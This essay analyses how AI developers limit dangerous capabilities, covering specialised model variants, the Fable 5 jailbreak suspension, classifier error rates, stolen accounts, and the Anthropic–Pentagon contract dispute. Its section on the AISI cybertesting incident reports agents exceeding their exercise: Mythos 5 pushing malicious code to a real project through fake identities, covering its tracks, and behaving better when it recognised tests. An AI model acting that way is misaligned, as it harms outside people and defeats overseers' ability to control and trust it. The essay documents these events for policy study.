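OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded neither version reached "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

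The study is a much better test than counting how often a released model refuses, because an attacker will remove the refusals. But it may underestimate the worst case, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not put back the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI was also judging its own product, though it ran some of the biology tests with SecureBio, an outside non-profit.

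A more basic objection is that comparing each model with those already available can justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well. The results are also more than a year old. Because the main comparisons tested each version in the field it was trained for, they show little about whether training in biology changes a model's behaviour elsewhere.

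### What developers test outside the specialty

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card contains no test results from outside biology and chemistry. OpenAI's explanation is that the variant's other abilities are comparable to GPT-5.5's and that it received the same safety training. OpenAI states, without giving figures, that the variant's cyber abilities are at or below GPT-5.5's. It relies on its assessment of GPT-5.5 for AI self-improvement because the variant's additional training data were about biology. OpenAI also offers the variant to selected government bodies for work such as biodefence, but the card has no separate results for that use.

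This reasoning is fair for abilities, since training on biology is unlikely to make a model much better at hacking or AI research. It is much weaker for behaviour, because emergent misalignment and weakened refusals both occur when the training data are unrelated to the behaviour that changes. OpenAI also deliberately trained this variant not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, so an obvious check is whether it became more compliant in other fields. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) already includes tests for disallowed content, jailbreaks and accidental destruction of data. Running the same tests on the variant and publishing both sets of results would answer much of the question with little extra work.

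At launch, OpenAI reported only cyber tests for GPT-5.6-Cyber, though it promised a system card with further evaluations. It acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and misalignment, and advised customers to run them in isolated environments. OpenAI seems to be giving newer variants more attention. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has separate sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

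OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published in November 2026, describes a model trained to stay "within the scope that researchers set". Scope here refers to the security work the model is permitted to do. A model could stay within that scope and still answer a question about growing a virus, so this training does not confine the model to cybersecurity.

### Models that know only one field

A more reliable way to keep a model within a domain is to give it few abilities outside that domain from the start. A protein model such as ESM-2, trained only on protein sequences, can still be dangerous within biology, but it can't write an exploit or plan a military campaign, whatever the prompt.

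Distillation might also produce a model that stays within one field. A developer could train a small model, starting from random weights as Lee and colleagues did, on a general model's answers to questions in that field. Starting from an existing general model would be easier, but the resulting model would keep the general model's other knowledge.

Narrow models suit fixed tasks, such as ranking protein sequences or recognising vehicles in a photograph. They are less promising for cybersecurity, because an agent that attacks or defends a network has to read documentation, write code, manage its time and recover from mistakes. gpt-oss lacked these general skills, and a model specialised for cybersecurity would need so many of them that it might no longer be narrow.

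Narrow models are also losing their advantage in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that general models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. General models can operate the specialised tools too, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's protein-design tests. A drug company that chose a narrow model for safety would therefore give up a system that can plan an experiment, run the software and interpret the results. It would probably do so only if the general model were unavailable or much more expensive.

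## Whether access restrictions keep out the wrong users

As long as customers prefer general models to narrow ones, developers have to restrict capabilities by user. Claude Fable 5 is the main test of this approach so far. It is the public version of a model whose hacking and biology skills Anthropic reserves for approved users of Mythos 5. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government decided that the restrictions were not working.

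### The suspension of Fable 5

Before releasing Fable, Anthropic ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders for finding faults, above all a universal jailbreak. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Another outside tester sent Fable harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first test, and Anthropic warned at launch that it probably could not rule one out.

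Anthropic put the total testing time at thousands of hours, including tests by governments and its own staff. That is still modest for a model with hundreds of millions of users. If one in a million users of a model with 200 million users spent 20 hours trying to get past the safeguards, those 200 people would add another 4,000 hours.

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that by Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told senior officials that Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud backer, so it had no obvious reason to want the model withdrawn. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or because the government had asked for its opinion.

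The order required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The United States had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

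The two sides disagree about what happened in between. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company was given 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Both sides agree they spoke before the order, and Amodei reportedly argued on those calls that the bypass was narrow.

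The government's concern was reasonable. An official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level, so a hole in Fable's safeguards might expose abilities that attackers could not get elsewhere. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the same bypass. But Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with the company.

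Anthropic thought the bypass was trivial. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the flaws in the demonstration the company had seen as minor and already known. Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Fable had identified a number of software flaws and written code to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could also identify these flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

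This is strong evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing dangerous out of Fable. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. The evidence about the barrier is weaker, because a technique that works on easy flaws might also work on hard ones. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to work that Fable's classifiers block as a precaution. The most useful test would apply the same technique to tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do, but Anthropic's account does not describe such a test.

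Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding and debugging more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable became available again the next day.

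The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 first, on June 26, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The configuration with fewer safeguards therefore returned several days before the one with more. Officials presumably allowed this because they knew who would be using it, and they seem to have trusted that restriction on users more than a classifier.

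By September, Anthropic was letting the public model look for software flaws, which had been the main reason for the suspension. This supports the view that the original bypass was minor, but it also means the government and Anthropic spent two weeks defending a restriction that Anthropic relaxed within three months.

### Which bypasses should count

Anthropic's broader objection was to the standard the government had applied. Every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, it argued, so a rule that withdrew a model whenever somebody found one would stop nearly all new releases. That seems right, but it leaves open which jailbreaks are serious enough to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

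- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already provide;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

Amazon's bypass would score low on the first criterion. The scale would have given the two sides a more specific question to argue about than whether a jailbreak existed. But it rates techniques without covering who has them, which was part of the government's reported concern. Developers would also have a reason to score their own failures leniently. Anthropic has promised to share serious findings and its new safeguards with the government, which could then check the scores.

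### Misses and false alarms

A classifier can miss harmful requests or block harmless ones, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests misses 10. If it also blocks 5% of the 999,000 harmless requests, it blocks 49,950 of them, or about fifty for every harmful request it blocks.

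More generally, if $h$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $d$ the share of those that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it blocks by mistake, then:

$$\text{share of blocks that are correct} = \frac{hd}{hd + (1-h)f}$$

Because $h$ is tiny, even a small $f$ produces far more false alarms than correct detections. A developer can reduce the false alarms by moving the boundary, which lets more harmful requests through, or by building a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The figures below are invented, like those in the example.

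| Classifier | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, with 5% false alarms | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Same classifier with a looser boundary: catches 97%, with 1% false alarms | 30 | 9,990 | 8.9% |
| Better classifier: catches 99%, with 0.75% false alarms | 10 | about 7,500 | 12% |

A company can reduce false alarms by improving its classifier or by making it less strict. Users would welcome either change, but a less strict classifier would also help attackers. It is hard for people outside the company to tell which change caused the drop in false alarms.

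The ten misses are also more serious than they may seem, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. The attacker would be blocked 99 times on average before getting through, which gives the company many chances to notice and is a good reason to keep records of traffic. But real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from each block and can reuse a trick that works. A single person might therefore account for all ten misses.

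### How Anthropic has adjusted the balance

The August change to Fable's biology safeguards allowed ordinary medical and educational questions. In Anthropic's tests, it cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. The company checked that the new classifier still generally stops harmful and dual-use research, but did not report how often it fails to.

The cyber safeguards followed in September. Anthropic says that people using Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of that drop comes from Anthropic's decision to allow searches for flaws, and that part isn't evidence that the classifier is more accurate. Anthropic also commissioned two outside organisations to test the new safeguards, and reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

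Outsiders can now check some of these claims about biology. SecureBio, the non-profit that helped OpenAI to test gpt-oss, has built a benchmark called BioTIER and now runs it regularly on models from ten developers. It contains 542 prompts by experts with doctoral-level knowledge, in three tiers of risk:

- Catastrophe Avoidance covers the few most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict.
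- Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern covers risky topics that verified researchers should be able to discuss.
- Related Biology covers harmless topics and some that lie close to the boundary.

A model for the general public should refuse prompts in the first two tiers and answer those in the third, so each model gets one score for refusing and another for answering. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the benign prompts on October 29, 2026, and 56.7% on November 5, while its refusal score stayed near 99%. This suggests that Anthropic has improved its classifier and not just made it more permissive, though more than two-fifths of the benign prompts still went unanswered. Opus 5.5 has safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, so the results are also indirect evidence about Fable.

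Other developers have made this trade-off differently. Grok 4.7 answers at least 97% of the benign prompts, but its refusal score fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal score rose from 46% to 74% between two earlier runs. Its refusals came from the model itself before the rise, but a separate system made almost all of them afterwards, so Google had probably added or tightened a filter. In each case, the developer's launch documents would have given a reader the wrong idea of the safeguards in use.

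Watts thought that rivals had to guess how wide each country's nuclear firebreak was. BioTIER lets anyone measure part of an AI model's firebreak and see it change from week to week. The measurement is partial because a fixed set of prompts can't show what happens when a user is refused and tries something else. Anthropic says that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A score of 99% on known prompts is therefore weak evidence of how well a model's restrictions would stop them.

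### Stolen, shared and resold access

An intruder who uses somebody else's access does not need to defeat a classifier. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model Anthropic restricted to cyber defenders, on the day Anthropic announced the programme. The group met in a private channel on the chat service Discord. To locate the model, it combined the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices.

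Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the news broke about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating the report and had found no sign that the intrusion affected its core systems. Only a small number of organisations were supposed to have the model, so unfamiliar users should have been easier to spot than on a public service. The failure was in ordinary security at a supplier, so checking the main customers more carefully would not have prevented it.

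Thieves also take over the accounts of ordinary customers. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in late August Anthropic began locking people out because malware had stolen their login sessions. The malware copies a small file that a browser uses to prove its owner has already logged in. A thief with this file needs neither the password nor the second code that many services ask for, according to *Anthropic почала примусово виходити з акаунтів користувачів Claude* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on Engadget's. Logging the thief out helps only temporarily, because malware still on the computer can steal the next session.

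Researchers at the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks found that criminals trade Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini accounts, and that some services resell access for less than a normal subscription. Сизов (2026), in *Хакери крадуть токени Claude у передплатників*, relays a case from TechCrunch in which a British consultant saw the usage on a Claude account rise from 45% to 55% of its limit while nobody was working. Anthropic traced it to a compromised session and concluded that an outside service had probably been using the account to handle other people's requests.

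These thieves mostly seem to want cheap computing. A stolen public account comes with the public safeguards, so it doesn't give them access to Mythos. But the same malware might give them access if it infected an approved tester's computer, so Anthropic has good reason to require tighter control of devices in its higher tiers than in its lowest.

Resale also weakens the monitoring meant to catch what the classifiers miss. If a reseller spreads an attacker's requests over fifty stolen accounts and mixes them with requests from hundreds of other customers, no single account's records reveal the attack. Fake accounts, which Anthropic says are often used by the thousands to copy its models through distillation, have the same effect. An attacker who expects to be blocked 99 times before getting through could spread those attempts over 99 accounts.

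False claims of defensive work are harder to assess. Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have published how many applicants they reject for lying, or how many approved users they later remove. Checks on employment, accreditation and institutional history should stop most criminals, who have none of these things. The checks are weaker against governments, which can provide a real laboratory, a real employer and published scientists, so the best-resourced attackers may pass most easily. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes.

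### Governments as gatekeepers

A government can help with that problem, since it may know things about an applicant that a company cannot find out. In June 2026 the US government went further and decided who could use a new model. OpenAI announced on June 26 that GPT-5.6 Sol would at first go only to customers approved by the Trump administration, about 20 in all, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). A few hours later, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 could return.

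OpenAI complied with the request but said that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default. It expected to offer Sol more widely within weeks. It also said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's own risk threshold. By OpenAI's account, then, the restriction was a precaution against undemonstrated risks.

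President Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month that let the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and officials began using the procedure before they had finished it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was choosing "company by company" without a law, a process or oversight. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so under a transparent process set out in law.

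This criticism concerns the effectiveness of the access restrictions as well as their fairness. A company can't design safeguards that satisfy the government if it can't predict which customers or faults the government will object to. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the Fable directive might also make AI companies less open with the government. If reporting a minor bypass can get a product taken off the market, companies have a reason to look for fewer bypasses.

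Nationality was a poor basis for the restriction. The June order covered British hospital staff and Anthropic's own foreign engineers but not American criminals. It also required information about users' nationality that Anthropic didn't have. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. If developers built such controls, a future order would not have to shut out everyone, but hundreds of millions of people might have to prove who they are before using a general-purpose tool.

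### An approved user and an unapproved attack

Even if access restrictions kept out all the wrong users, they would not control what a model does once an approved user has set it to work, as AISI discovered in July 2026.

AISI was testing seven models on a hacking exercise. Each ran as an agent, working on its own over many steps, and had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To see what the models could do at their best, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. On July 28 its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

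According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. They took 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

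AISI accepts part of the blame. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet for attacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise appear unsolvable within its intended scope. But Mythos 5 also behaved this way in runs where it had everything it needed.

Mythos 5 might be excused if it thought the people were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by replaying the exercise in a simulated setting. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but it gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, though the results were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

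Newer Claude models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the models had improved or had recognised that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the models behave well mainly because they recognise tests, the improvement could disappear on an approved customer's real network.

AISI is about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could find, so stricter vetting would have made no difference. Trusted access may have made matters worse by removing classifiers that stop users from attacking systems and might also stop the model from doing so unasked. AISI says that the configurations it tested are not commercially available and that it has no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. But Anthropic's approved cyber defenders also use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, and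 many of them presumably give it internet access.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other such cases, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during exercises by a single testing partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. Few of those transcripts can have involved a model with both a hacking task and a live connection, so the behaviour may be less rare under those conditions than the search suggests. One run in twelve went wrong when AISI supplied both.

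AISI is adding network controls that limit what an agent can reach, and live monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Approved customers could use the same measures, which would work whether a dangerous action began with the user or with the model.

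## Whether contract terms and licences hold

AISI could stop its runaway agents because it controlled the machines they ran on. A company that sells a model to an army usually doesn't control the army's machines, so what the army does with the model depends largely on the contract. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, disputed two clauses in such a contract. Two courts heard the case, and their records show how much the clauses could have achieved.

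### Two exclusions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military mostly used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, under looser terms than the public's. By January 2026 these terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

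In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until the afternoon of February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

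The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on March 3, under two laws. On March 4 the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

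### Who decides what is allowed

The Pentagon mainly argued that elected officials, not Anthropic, should have the authority to decide what the armed forces may do. If every supplier added its own exclusions, a commander would have to know whose model was in each system before using it. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had offered to allow exceptions, but only if the Pentagon called the company for permission when it needed one. That seems unlikely to work during a missile attack.

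The Pentagon also worried about reliability. Anthropic trains each version of Claude to behave in certain ways, and a model trained to refuse some military tasks might refuse at a critical moment. A milder problem of this kind occurred in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had to help fix it. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

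Anthropic argued that it knew its model's weaknesses better than the customer did. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than the user intended. He also thought the law had fallen behind. An agency can lawfully buy location records and read public posts, but most people have been protected because nobody had time to piece it all together. AI removes that protection without anyone breaking a law. Anthropic added that it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

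The dispute depends mainly on whether the law already forbids the uses Anthropic feared. If it does, the exclusions would have restricted the Pentagon very little. If it doesn't, a private company was filling a gap left by Congress, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is better than leaving the gap. I think the Pentagon's argument about authority decisively shows that a government need not buy a model with limits it dislikes. It does much less to justify punishing the seller, because a company that declines a contract has not vetoed anything.

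### Two designations and two rulings

Congress requires challenges under the two laws to be filed in different courts, so Anthropic sued twice on March 9. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended one designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Her injunction still let the Pentagon stop using Claude by ordinary means. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to spare one company a financial loss by managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

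The final rulings also had opposite outcomes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's opinion at length.

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, on the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product |
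| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Largely to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, because the Pentagon gave it no notice beforehand | Yes, because it could respond afterwards and the matter was urgent |

The appeals court did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that a supplier's motives are irrelevant under the broader law, since its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the statute lists "manipulate" with sabotage and malicious functions, she concluded that the word means deceiving the customer, which Anthropic had not done. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised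 the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

The courts disagreed most clearly about motive. Lin's best evidence was the timing. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without the Pentagon calling them a security risk, and the threats began only after the argument reached the newspapers. Michael's friendly email of March 4 is also hard to reconcile with his memo of two days earlier, in which he called Anthropic a hostile party. The majority's account is supported by the simpler fact that Hegseth set a deadline for accepting a term and acted when it passed.

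The cases were about how heavily the government may penalise a company for refusing to remove the exclusions. Neither court ruled that the Pentagon had to accept them or that it was wrong to want them removed. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request in briefs (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The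 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The Pentagon did not wait for the outcome. In June it was already testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). By September 11 it was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In early October, 정 reported, citing the BBC, that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude (*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026). It had meant to stop by the end of August, but too many systems depended on the model, including Maven Smart System, a platform run by the data company Palantir, where Claude sorted and analysed intelligence.

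### What a vendor can see

A firebreak works only if the parties can see a crossing. The evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes in unusual detail how little Anthropic could see:

1. Anthropic delivered a finished model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors.
2. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested the model and decided whether to use it.
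3. Once it was running, Anthropic could not read the prompts, change the model or switch it off.
4. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

Lin described the exclusions as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. That inability helped the company in court. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle, and by the summer the government had stopped defending that claim before Lin. But the same inability makes the exclusions a poor firebreak. If the Pentagon had signed and then secretly used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak.

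Anthropic also took a risk by asking how Claude was used. One of its executives had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January raid on Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, but Michael's memo still listed the question among the reasons for treating the company as a threat. A vendor has no practical way to check that its terms are being kept if it can't see what its customer does and its questions count against it.

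Anthropic could instead try to train the limits into the model. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on this possibility. It accepted that Anthropic had no hidden switch in the models already delivered, but the Pentagon would need new versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. But training would be an unreliable barrier, because the model has no way to detect whether its answer will go to a person or a missile. The Pentagon would also test each version first, and could reject one that refused too much.

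A better check would be an inspector with a security clearance who could read the logs and report violations to Congress. The Pentagon's systems already produced risk scores that such an inspector could use. The Pentagon would have to consent, but its main objection was to giving a company any say over operations, and an inspector wouldn't do that.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said it had two red lines similar to Anthropic's, against mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons, and a third against high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language it published allowed all lawful purposes. The weapons clause barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. After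 strong criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording within days to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

Critics read these clauses as restating the law. The weapons clause is the easiest to attack because it relies on a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase leaves plenty of room for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. That would be a protection if a court enforced it, but OpenAI would first have to learn of a violation and then be willing to sue its customer. The word "intentional" is another weak point, because part of Amodei's worry about surveillance was that a model would collect more than anyone intended.

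Amodei was harsher in a leaked memo to his staff, calling the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and accusing OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his customer, so his judgement deserves somewhat less weight.

OpenAI's contract terms are weaker than Anthropic's, but if its arrangement works as described, it may be better able to see how its models are used. OpenAI said it would supply the models only through the cloud, keep control of its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. It has published no evidence of how much those staff can see on classified networks, or of what they could do about a use that was lawful but crossed one of the company's red lines.

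Other suppliers appear to have resisted less. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many vendors who had never raised such concerns. Under his January order, every new contract for AI services should contain the "any lawful use" wording. For the Pentagon as a whole, the limits on AI use are therefore now roughly those set by the law and its own policies.

### A licence on downloaded weights

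Terms are even weaker when the customer holds the weights and has never signed anything in person. The licence for Meta's Llama models prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. In June 2024, six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described the chatbot ChatBIT. They had built it by fine-tuning an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model to answer military questions, with intelligence work in mind.

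Meta did not learn of this use from the model itself, because a downloaded copy sends no data back to the company. The use became public because the researchers wrote a paper about it. When journalists asked in November 2024, Meta called the use unauthorised and contrary to its policy, and said that one outdated model hardly mattered given how much China was spending on AI. Meta could do little else, because an American company has no realistic way to sue a Chinese military institute over a licence.

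Meta was probably right that the harm was small. ChatBIT was trained on a very small dataset of about 100,000 military dialogues, and nobody has shown that the Chinese army used it. But the licence clearly failed to prevent this use of the model. The researchers named the model in print, which suggests that they didn't fear the consequences. Users who do fear them can keep quiet, so the number of known violations is a poor guide to the real number.

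### Terms that developers changed themselves

Even if customers comply with a developer's limits, the developer can withdraw them. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its published policy. It kept a rule against using its services to develop weapons or harm people, and said it wanted to allow national security work such as cyber defence. By June 2025 it had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

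Google made a larger reversal in February 2025, when it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It had made the promise in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Google defended the change by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to that end. Days after the ChatBIT reports, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors, a use its published policy had ruled out.

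There was a reasonable case for each change. A ban on all military use also rules out translating manuals and protecting hospital networks, and it is odd for a company to keep its model from its own country's army while a rival army downloads it. But each company could change its policy without anyone's permission. Anthropic also gave up most of its restrictions during negotiations before it stopped at the last two. As Schelling would have recognised, a limit that has already moved several times gives the other side little reason to think it is final.

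Public promises still have some value. Google's lasted nearly seven years, and it gave employees something to hold the company to, which an unwritten intention would not have done. Such promises seem to work best when a company would lose staff or damage its reputation by breaking them and would give up little business by keeping them. By 2025, the business at stake was no longer small.

### Reasons not to cross

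If the Pentagon had signed, it would have had some reasons to respect the exclusions. Its lawyers take written terms seriously, a breach would have given a whistleblower something definite to report, and Claude was difficult to replace. Its refusal to sign is some evidence that it expected the terms to bind it, since a customer that planned to cheat could have signed and then ignored them. This isn't conclusive, because Hegseth also objected on principle to a company holding what he called a veto.

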